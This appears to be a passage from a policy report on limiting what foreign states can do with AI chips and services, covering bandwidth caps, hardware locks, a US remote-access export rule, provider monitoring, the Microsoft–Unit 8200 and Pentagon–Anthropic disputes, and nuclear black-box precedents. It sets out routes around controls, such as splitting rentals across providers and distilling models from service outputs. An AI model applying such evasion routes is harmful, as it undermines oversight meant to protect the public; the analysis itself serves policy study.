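A strict bandwidth cap would still hinder this kind of training. At 1 megabit per second, even the data-saving method would take five years, while the link could carry the text traffic of several servers. But a further tenfold reduction in data sent would cut the training time to six months, and a cap that strict would inconvenience any ministry that sends scanned documents or recordings.

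Low-communication training still needs fast links inside each group. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory, so the 100-billion-parameter model would need at least three servers exchanging data at every step. A cap therefore has to apply between small groups of chips inside the data centre. If it applies only to the building's outside connection, the customer can use all the chips inside for training.

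A supplier that runs its own data centre could impose such a cap today, since network switches can already limit speed. Once it has exported the chips, it can't rely on the switches, because the new owner can replace them.

### Earlier sales of weakened chips to China

The United States has tried a version of this. Its October 2022 export controls covered chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which kept the processing power but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with one that covered powerful chips regardless of link speed. By then Chinese developers had bought many H800s, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

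This shows that the cap was too loose, not that caps can't work. The H800's links still carried about 400 GB per second, roughly 3,200 times the speed in the example above.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory. Memory speed usually limits how quickly a chip can generate tokens, so the H20 was good at inference and poor at training. Of the chips the United States had let Nvidia sell to China in large numbers, it was the closest to an inference chip, but a buyer could still match the processing power of one H100 with about seven H20s.

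In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of the stronger H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. The buyer also had to screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. By then the government was controlling how many chips were shipped and who used them more than how the chips were designed.

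### Why the line is blurring

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which is inference. If the share is 80%, a laboratory that moves this work to rented inference chips can do five times as much reinforcement learning on the training chips it already owns.

Generating attempts and updating the weights don't have to happen near each other. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this way. Scattered computers generated attempts and sent back the text, while a central group of chips updated the weights and periodically distributed new copies. To a supplier watching the network, most of the scattered computers would have looked much like machines serving users.

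Besides distillation, developers use inference to create training data by having their own model generate many answers and keeping the best. Renting inference also frees a recipient's own chips for training. A recipient that had split its chips evenly between serving users and research could double its training capacity this way.

Inference can also be dangerous without any training. A state that holds a capable model can get more out of it by running more copies or letting each copy work for longer. If the model can find software flaws, 10,000 copies searching at once are a much greater threat than ten. A supplier that prevented all training would still have to decide how much inference to allow.

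### Building the limit into the chips

In RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set" design, in which each chip can exchange data only with a few others chosen at the factory. This is harder to evade than a cap in the building's network, because the owner would have to defeat a restriction built into the chips themselves. Chipmakers would have to design it into future products, so it can't help with chips already in use.

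A fixed set works best when the permitted group is big enough to run a model but too small to train one. Eight H100s meet this condition for the 100-billion-parameter model, since they have more than the 200 GB of memory needed to run it and far less than the 1,600 GB usually needed to train it. The condition is harder to meet for the largest models, because a group big enough to run them can also train smaller ones. Nvidia's GB300 racks join 72 chips with roughly 20,000 GB of memory in total, partly so that customers can run very large models quickly. At 16 bytes per parameter, one rack has enough memory to train a model of over a trillion parameters. It would do so very slowly, but it could train a smaller model comfortably.

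Several companies sell chips for inference, but the label usually means that a chip runs models cheaply, not that it can't train them. Limiting a chip to low-precision numbers doesn't prevent training for long either, because training methods have also moved to lower precision. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, where 16-bit had been usual.

A chip that can't train models at all would need to have its model built in. The start-up Taalas showed one in early 2026, with the weights of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fixed in its circuits. Such a chip separates use from training almost completely, so suppliers could provide it to clinics or schools under an access agreement with little worry. But the built-in model can't improve or learn about a new law, and a small model from 2024 can do only simple work. Nobody has shown that the approach would suit a frontier model,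 which might be out of date before its chips left the factory.

Offline licences, which the supplier has to keep renewing, have some commercial precedent. Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a digital licence. Those locks only had to deter ordinary customers, but a licence for AI chips would have to withstand a state with the chips in its own laboratory. The main weakness of licences for this purpose is that they control how long a chip runs, or how many operations it does, but not what the operations are for. A supplier could use licences to switch off the chips of a customer it had caught training models, but it would need another way to detect the training.

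### Checking what the chips have done

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to do that with records:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a full account of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account.
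4. They repeat short stretches of the declared runs to check that the account is true.

Inspectors can usually detect a large training run by examining a small share of chips, because such a run uses hundreds or thousands of them. If they check 1% at random, the chance of missing every chip in a 500-chip run is under 1%. The method is much less effective for small runs, with about a 60% chance of missing a 50-chip run. Inspectors also need to know where all the chips are, because a secret data centre keeps no records for them.

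Shavit set out the requirements for such a system, which was not yet ready to install. Two runs of the same training program can give slightly different weights, because chips round numbers and combine results in varying order. Inspectors therefore need a test that allows for small differences but still detects false accounts of the training. Developers would also have to let someone examine their data and models, perhaps on machines that both sides trust. Reinforcement learning complicates the records, because a chip that only generates attempts at a task receives new weights from elsewhere, as it would in any software update.

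MIRI's draft agreement combines many of these ideas in its article on chip use. Inspectors would continuously monitor clusters with more processing power than 16 H100s. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, have operators declare their workloads, and rerun some of those workloads on their own machines. They could also restrict link speeds, processing rates and numerical precision to keep inference distinguishable from training. If they still couldn't confirm that a cluster was obeying the rules, its owner would have to switch it off.

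This last provision is the draft's best answer to the blurring, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the owner instead of the inspector. Cameras, power meters and on-site inspectors are available now, while most controls inside chips are not. The weakness is political, because China and the United States would have to let foreign inspectors watch their most valuable computers, including some that do secret work, and accept that an inconclusive test could shut those computers down.

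### The US rule of November 2026

The rule the United States did adopt needs no new hardware and no foreign consent. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect four days later.

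US official texts now use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains in a footnote that an executive order changed the term. The rule therefore covers the computing power used for ordinary AI models, including ones far short of human ability.

Suppliers need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security to provide advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau decides applications case by case.

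The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or four full GB300 racks would exceed the limit. A Biden-era rule, which the government never enforced and has now repealed, would have let each customer import more than twice as much every year without a licence.

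#### Training, inference and models sold as a service

The limit applies to access to computing power, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s to answer its users' questions counts the same as one that rents them to train a model. The bureau says this much computing power can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and the dangers it names include weapons development and coordinated cyber-espionage.

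The rule can also apply to companies that sell finished AI services. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the limit can cover an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a restricted company. A Singaporean company that rented chips in Malaysia to serve a model to Chinese businesses could therefore fall under the rule, even though those businesses had no direct access to the chips.

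It is less clear how to count the chips in such a case, because a server may answer a Chinese bank one second and an Indonesian shop the next. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that companies will have to devise their own way of counting. The rule also removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of advanced models, so it treats rented computing more strictly than the models that run on it.

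Only one type of work is exempt from licensing. A data centre doesn't need a licence for computing it provides only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

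An online shop has to train its recommender as well as run it, so the exemption distinguishes recommenders from other applications, not inference from training. This is a sensible way to preserve a benefit, since a recommender can't write attack code. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a report to the government wouldn't by itself reveal the change in use.

#### Checking the customer's customers

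The chip seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the government presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to ask for this information, and data centres have a reason to provide it.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to restricted companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn recipients about this, even when the original sale needs no licence. Data centres already providing significant computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February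 2027 to continue.

The government also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

### How much 12 million units allows

At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, so a company that stayed just below the limit could train a model with that much computation in five or six months. The company would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 39 days.

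Training a frontier model takes much more computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take 750 H100s more than 50 years. The limit therefore stops a company from training a frontier model in one rented cluster, but it leaves enough capacity to train a good trailing-edge model, and plenty for fine-tuning or distillation. Unless the limit is revised, it will also allow more over time. If training methods keep improving at the rate MIRI cites, a year from now the same chips will be able to do training that takes three times as many today.

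A cluster of 750 H100s has about 94 eight-chip servers. If each server generated 5,000 tokens a second during inference and each AI agent used 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 9,400 agents at once. That is enough for a large public service or a serious hacking campaign.

Low-communication training may also offer a way around the limit. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work "as a unified whole", so one cloud company can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster into several small sites. But a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and synchronise the ten groups itself every few hundred steps. It would have nearly 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, though each rental would be below the limit. The government might argue that the developer had linked the sites, but the providers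 might never learn of one another.

AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) also points out that the text leaves open whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. Ten Chinese customers in one data centre could together use ten times as much computing power under the first reading as under the second.

### Will it hold?

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that the government will clarify this, but for now a Chinese company can apparently rent chips in Virginia that it couldn't freely rent in Malaysia.

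The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that export controls didn't cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill that would give it the power to control this. Congress hasn't passed the bill. The bureau now says that a 2023 control already covered data centres whose main remote user was a restricted company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable.

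The rule could matter a great deal if the government enforces it. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. They supply a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These figures come from ChinaTalk's own model, and its previous estimate of the overall share, in April, was more than a third. The six-month delay in the title of ChinaTalk's article would be useful but temporary.

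ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path more likely than either strict enforcement or a transactional approach to China. An access agreement would create similar uncertainty for the recipient. If it depended on licences decided case by case, it would want some assurance that the supplier wouldn't withhold them for unrelated reasons.

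### Renting out a running model instead of the chips

A supplier can provide inference alone by running the model itself and accepting only requests from customers. Customers then can't start programs of their own, whereas on a rented bare machine they could run any program, including a training program. Cloud companies already sell both kinds of service, so this needs no new chips.

The supplier could offer its own model this way, or an open-weight one, or a version that the recipient had trained on its own archives. A recipient that supplies the model could use the service to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. But this training works best when the machines generating the attempts receive new weights every few minutes or hours. A tax office might update its model a few times a year, so a limit of one new version a month would hardly affect it but would seriously hamper the training.

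This is a better control than most built into chips, because it restricts something that ordinary users seldom need. But a recipient can still save the answers and train on them elsewhere, and it must trust the supplier with its requests and, in the last case, with its model. Hosting the service on the recipient's territory would reduce the need for trust, but the supplier would then have to rely on protected hardware to keep the recipient from running other programs.

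## Can a supplier limit what a foreign government does with an AI service?

A supplier that runs the model itself can refuse harmful requests and close the account of a customer that keeps making them, but only if it knows what the customer is doing. A tax office may accept being monitored, but armies and intelligence agencies usually won't, so suppliers have the least control over them even though they could do the most harm.

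### Contracts, refusals, tiers and suspension

Cheung, a fellow of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, writes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that OpenAI's current policies forbid national-security and intelligence work without the company's approval. Microsoft (2025) says its terms require human oversight of AI and bind a defence ministry like any other customer. But a state can override such terms by law. Cheung describes a Chinese scholar's proposal that Beijing let Chinese companies distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

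Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or use a classifier to block them before they reach the model. Both methods check every request without a person reading it, but they can use only the information they are given. If an officer asks for a translation of a phone call, the text doesn't show whether a judge approved the recording.

Under tiered access, a supplier reserves dangerous functions for customers it has vetted. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Tiers suit functions that few customers need. But a supplier that has confirmed who a customer is still can't be sure what it will do with those functions. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helps defend the country's networks, but it is part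 of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A supplier that approved the centre would have to trust it not to share the tool with colleagues who break into other countries' systems.

The supplier can also monitor requests and suspend any customer it catches breaking the rules, but governments have good reasons to hide their requests. An intelligence agency's questions can reveal whom it is watching and what it has failed to find out. To keep them secret, the agency can run the model on a disconnected machine, where the supplier can't monitor its use, or choose a company that promises not to monitor requests.

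### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025, after reports that Israel's military was using its technology in Gaza, Microsoft said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence of harm to people or breaches of its terms. It also said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's Defence Ministry did in a government cloud supplied by other companies.

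On 6 August, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), The Guardian described a system that captured millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

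Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had found support for parts of The Guardian's report in Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, which showed how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services.

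Neither Microsoft nor Covington opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers not to. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that the company couldn't access. Microsoft's earlier reviews had also relied on documents and interviews with its employees, and found nothing wrong. The company's records helped confirm a specific allegation, but Microsoft hadn't detected the misuse on its own.

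The suspension also came too late to keep the data in place. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries The Guardian's reporting, says the unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military didn't respond to The Guardian, according to CBS News.

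By May 2026, the ministry had moved large parts of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google and was planning a smaller contract with Microsoft, according to an Israeli newspaper report cited by The Decoder. The head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal inquiry into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts and a new way for employees to raise concerns.

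Israel's government cloud contract with Amazon and Google, known as Project Nimbus, had already protected it against suspension. The Wire, citing leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, reports that the contract prohibits both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service. If the report is accurate, a government with enough bargaining power can remove a supplier's limits before it starts using the service.

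In this case, Microsoft could switch off only its own service. Doing so made the surveillance less convenient and lost Microsoft business, but there is no sign that it ended the programme. Microsoft's power was narrower than the "kill switches" over state surveillance that Lawfare argues technology companies now hold.

### The Pentagon's response to Anthropic

A state can also punish a supplier for setting limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic later sought assurances that the department wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

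In March 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations allow it to exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

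The appeals court treated Claude's limits themselves as a security risk. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation. The court found this concern reasonable and ruled that the law could apply even if Anthropic had no hostile intent.

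According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and Anthropic had resolved the refusals. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Any defence ministry could use the same reasoning against a foreign model. Commanders would also see refusals that the supplier considers a safeguard as a risk that the system might stop working in battle.

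Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

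On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic's products were still "definitely supply chain risks". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits Anthropic had sought in the talks. The article also says the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after those talks collapsed.

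The dispute is imperfect evidence of how an access agreement would work, because Anthropic was a private company resisting its own government. If two states had written the limits into a treaty, the supplier's government would back it in enforcing them, and the recipient would have accepted them in advance. The recipient's army might still decide not to rely on the service.

### How the United States checks exported weapons

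The United States has for decades used end-use checks to verify, before or after delivery, that recipients use products as agreed. Its main programmes for weapons depend on documents, inspections and the recipient's cooperation.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that private companies export under licence. Officials check the buyer before granting a licence, before shipment or after delivery. In fiscal year 2022 they began 305 checks in more than 60 countries, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. They closed 226 cases that year and judged 67 (30%) unfavourable.

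The unfavourable share was more than 40% in 2019, more than a third in 2024 and less than a third in 2025, according to summaries by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These figures don't measure how many weapons were diverted, since a case can be unfavourable if the foreign company didn't reply or if details in the application didn't match. The State Department also chooses many of these transactions because they look suspicious, so the share is probably higher than it would be for arms exports in general.

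The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government transfers to other governments. For sensitive equipment such as night-vision devices, American officials visit the recipient, compare the items with a list and inspect the seals. These checks work only if the list is accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Northern Triangle* that the responsible US offices in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras had all drawn up inaccurate lists. GAO recommended that the department specify who must verify the data, but the department disagreed, saying its guidance already covered this.

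A 2025 GAO report found that the State Department investigated possible violations inconsistently and didn't make the status or findings of its investigations clear. Defense Department staff abroad told the auditors they used "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to report, according to The Intercept (2025). The Intercept also reported that tracking in Ukraine improved markedly after the United States added staff and expanded its inspections, so some of these weaknesses come from a lack of resources.

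The Commerce Department checks exports of chips and other goods with both civilian and military uses, and in 2020 it took over most licensing of non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms. GAO's *Export Controls* found that staffing gaps, limited training, potentially conflicting duties and poor data on timeliness hampered the department's monitoring of those firearms. Its November 2026 chip rule adds checks on who rents computing power, but identifying renters doesn't show what they do with the chips.

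### What carries over to an AI service

A provider that hosts a model can watch its customers much more closely than an arms exporter can. The US Defense Department said it was "not feasible" to monitor how recipients used American weapons in operations, according to a response quoted in a letter from three US senators that Vote Smart published. The department cited the volume of equipment, a lack of staff, poor access to areas of fighting and danger to its personnel. An AI provider can log every request as it arrives without sending anyone abroad. It can also stop the service within hours, while an arms exporter can't disable an ordinary rifle after delivery.

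The counting and sealing used to monitor physical equipment don't work for an AI service. An inspector with a list of 500 night-vision devices can see that 12 are missing, but an AI service has no equivalent of a missing device. The same model can plan an aid convoy or an invasion, and many of the requests would look alike.

An American inspector who checks the seal on a soldier's night-vision device doesn't learn where the soldier wore it, but one who reads a log of an army's AI requests might learn the army's whole plan. A government that has accepted weapons inspections for years could therefore reasonably refuse to let anyone monitor its use of AI.

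GAO's criticisms would apply to AI services too. A complete log doesn't help if nobody has defined a violation, or if the officials who receive a warning don't have to act on it.

### Checking use without reading everything

A supplier could protect a government's secrets by having a classifier read every request and report only apparent violations. Suppose civil servants make a million requests a day, of which 10 are forbidden. If the classifier catches 90% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will report about nine violations and 1,000 harmless requests. More than 99% of the requests the supplier reads will be harmless, and some of those may contain secrets.

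The classifier could instead report a user only after three flags in one day. If each civil servant made 20 requests a day and the errors were independent, it would wrongly report someone about once every 18 days. It would still almost certainly catch the person making 10 forbidden requests. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because a police unit that investigates bomb-makers would trigger the classifier repeatedly. A government that wanted to cheat could also spread its forbidden requests over many accounts.

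The classifier could run in protected hardware, so that both sides could confirm which version was running and that only its reports left the machine. But if the government called a report a false alarm, the supplier would have to see the request or take the government's word.

A neutral auditor could look at the request and tell the supplier only whether it broke the rules. Covington's investigation for Microsoft was much more limited, since Microsoft chose the firm and the investigation did not examine the customer's files. An auditor with full access would need a security clearance from the recipient government, which would usually make it a crime to reveal what the files contained. The auditor might also depend on that government for future work.

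Microsoft faced a similar problem with its own employees. Its inquiry reportedly examined whether Israeli staff felt torn between the company and the military. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company has since decided to change how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances. A health ministry or a police force might accept a neutral auditor, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to.

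Usage totals reveal even less, and they helped Microsoft confirm the allegations against Unit 8200. An agreement could set a daily limit for each ministry and type of work, and the supplier could ask questions if the health ministry began transcribing a million phone calls a day. This could expose mass surveillance, which needs a lot of storage and processing, but it wouldn't reveal that five engineers were using the service to design a weapon.

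A supplier can't rely on any of these checks for the most dangerous functions, so it would do better to leave those functions out of the service. It could still offer ordinary functions to civilian ministries, where checks are easier and a missed violation usually does less harm.

### Military use of copied models

None of these limits apply to a model that a customer has trained on the service's answers. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and found several such models in military and security research. Members of a Chinese army unit, possibly part of the force that operates China's missiles, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code. They reported that the smaller models did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism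 laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. They collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used them to train a model that performed much better.

Another group, at a university with roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media. Cheung found that most of the research on surveillance and policing involved distilling Chinese models instead. In one case, a state-owned company worked on identifying faces in crowds with street cameras. Some of those Chinese models may have learned from Western ones.

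This is good evidence of military interest in distillation, but weak evidence that distillation has given China a dangerous capability. Summarising code is routine work, and Cheung says the papers describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. The evidence that researchers tried to hide their copying is also uneven. Judging by its title, one paper Cheung cites for this is about attacks on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model.

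Even so, OpenAI can't stop the army unit from using its code summariser by closing an account.

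## Has sealed technology stayed sealed in uranium enrichment and arms exports?

Exporters of uranium enrichment plants and weapons have decades of experience with black-box sharing. They have mostly kept their sealed equipment sealed, but most of the buyers were allies with little reason to open it. The worst leaks came through a contractor's employee, companies that sold parts, and a missile that failed to explode. Some states developed their own version of a technology after a supplier refused to share it.

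| Case | What the supplier withheld | How long it held | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's centrifuges, 1970s | All design knowledge | Under five years | People, then suppliers |
| European centrifuges in France and the United States | Design and manufacturing | Since 2010–11 | Nothing known |
| Russian centrifuges in China | Design and manufacturing | About 15 years at most | Independent development, perhaps helped by the Russian machines |
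| Angarsk enrichment centre | All enrichment technology | Since 2007 | Nothing known |
| Sidewinder missile | Its design, from the Soviet bloc | About two years in service | Captured equipment |
| F-35 fighter | Source code | No known leak of the code | Suppliers' computers leaked other design data |
| Submarine reactors for Australia | Fuel production and access to the fuel | Not yet delivered | Untested |
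| South Korea's fighter | Four technologies | About five years | Independent development |

### What a centrifuge does

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a reaction in most power stations. Reactor fuel needs roughly 3% to 6%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder at high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, which leaves a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the middle. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through a long series of them.

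Design knowledge matters because a centrifuge's cylinder must spin for years near the limit of what its material can bear, and a small flaw can destroy it. Engineers avoid years of failures if they have a proven design and a list of companies that can make the parts.

### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in 1971 to develop centrifuges together. The company meant to keep its designs inside the partnership and was not yet selling black boxes.

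Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, learned secret processes from Urenco's plant at Almelo while working for FDO, an Amsterdam contractor, rather than for Urenco itself, according to a declassified document published by the National Security Archive. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed atmosphere at Almelo, where workers without full clearance passed through the centrifuge building and colleagues often saw Khan there with a notebook. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that officials moved Khan to other work after catching him with secret documents he hadn't been assigned to translate. He left for Pakistan in late 1975, before Dutch intelligence had got far with its inquiry.

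Khan also knew where to buy the parts. The British MP Tam Dalyell told the House of Commons that this knowledge was possibly the most important thing Khan took, because Pakistan had too little industry to make the parts itself (Hansard 1979). Pakistan's buyers worked through dummy companies in Europe. A US cable held by the National Security Archive relays a student newspaper's claim that a Dutch company shipped 6,200 steel tubes to Pakistan in 1976 without an export licence.

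Dalyell said people in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years before Britain and West Germany heard about it. He argued that an earlier warning might have helped Britain understand why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which power centrifuge motors, and stop the sales.

The full extent of the loss took decades to emerge. *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, reports evidence that Pakistan also obtained know-how from the 4-M programme, which was developing a more advanced machine while Khan was at FDO. *Kernenergie in Nederland* (2005) repeats a radio programme's claim that the Dutch government had hidden this from parliament since 1979. Centrifuges later found in Iran and Libya came from the same Pakistani design. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison over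 letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts, but an appeals court acquitted him on a technicality.

Urenco's centrifuges soon became much better than the ones Khan had seen. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Urenco's early machines each produced one unit a year or less, while those of 2004 approached 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, takes about 5,000 units, which is a year's work for about 50 of the 2004 machines or 5,000 of the early ones. Pakistan's technology was far behind Urenco's but still good enough for a bomb, so even a long capability lag offers little protection when the older design is already dangerous.

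Iraq got help from suppliers too. According to a Wilson Center event summary, the physicist David Albright said that a German company, H+H Metalform, became a key supplier to Iraq's centrifuge programme. He said that neither inspectors nor export controls had discovered the programme, and that it came to light only because of the 1991 Gulf War.

### Plants whose operators can't see inside the machines

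Urenco's centrifuge business is now a separate manufacturer, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Urenco and the French company Areva (now Orano) became its equal owners in 2006. ETC designs and makes the centrifuges, which its owners use in their plants. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) calls plants with ETC machines black boxes "in principle", because their operators have no access to the technology inside.

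France benefited greatly under these terms. Pintat (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, explains that France had never had centrifuge technology. Its old plant pushed uranium gas through membranes, which took almost the entire output of three nuclear reactors. Centrifuges use about one-fiftieth as much energy, so the same amount of enrichment would need about 6% of one reactor's output. Areva licensed the technology but did not own it, and agreed to pay a royalty based on the capacity of the machines it received.

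The governments made keeping the technology sealed a treaty obligation in the *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (UK government, 2007). Owning shares in ETC gives a company no right to its classified information. If secrets go missing, the responsible national agency must promptly tell the others, which would rule out another four-year silence.

The treaty also restricts independent development. The four governments may not support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless they have first offered the project to ETC and it has declined. Urenco and Areva face the same restriction. An AI access agreement could include a similar clause, but when France accepted this one, it also got half of the company that owned the technology. A state that only rented a model would get much less for accepting it.

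In practice, sealed centrifuge technology isn't completely sealed. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas where ETC has shared limited design information with safety regulators and with people building the centrifuges. In the United States, a few people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Urenco's American subsidiary have received some of it. The French licence also promised Areva the know-how needed to build and operate its plant. A supplier can keep a machine's inner workings secret, but it has to share some information with the people responsible for running it safely.

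Urenco's American plant in Eunice, New Mexico, began operating in June 2010, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. France's new plant followed in 2011. There has been no public report of either operator copying the centrifuges.

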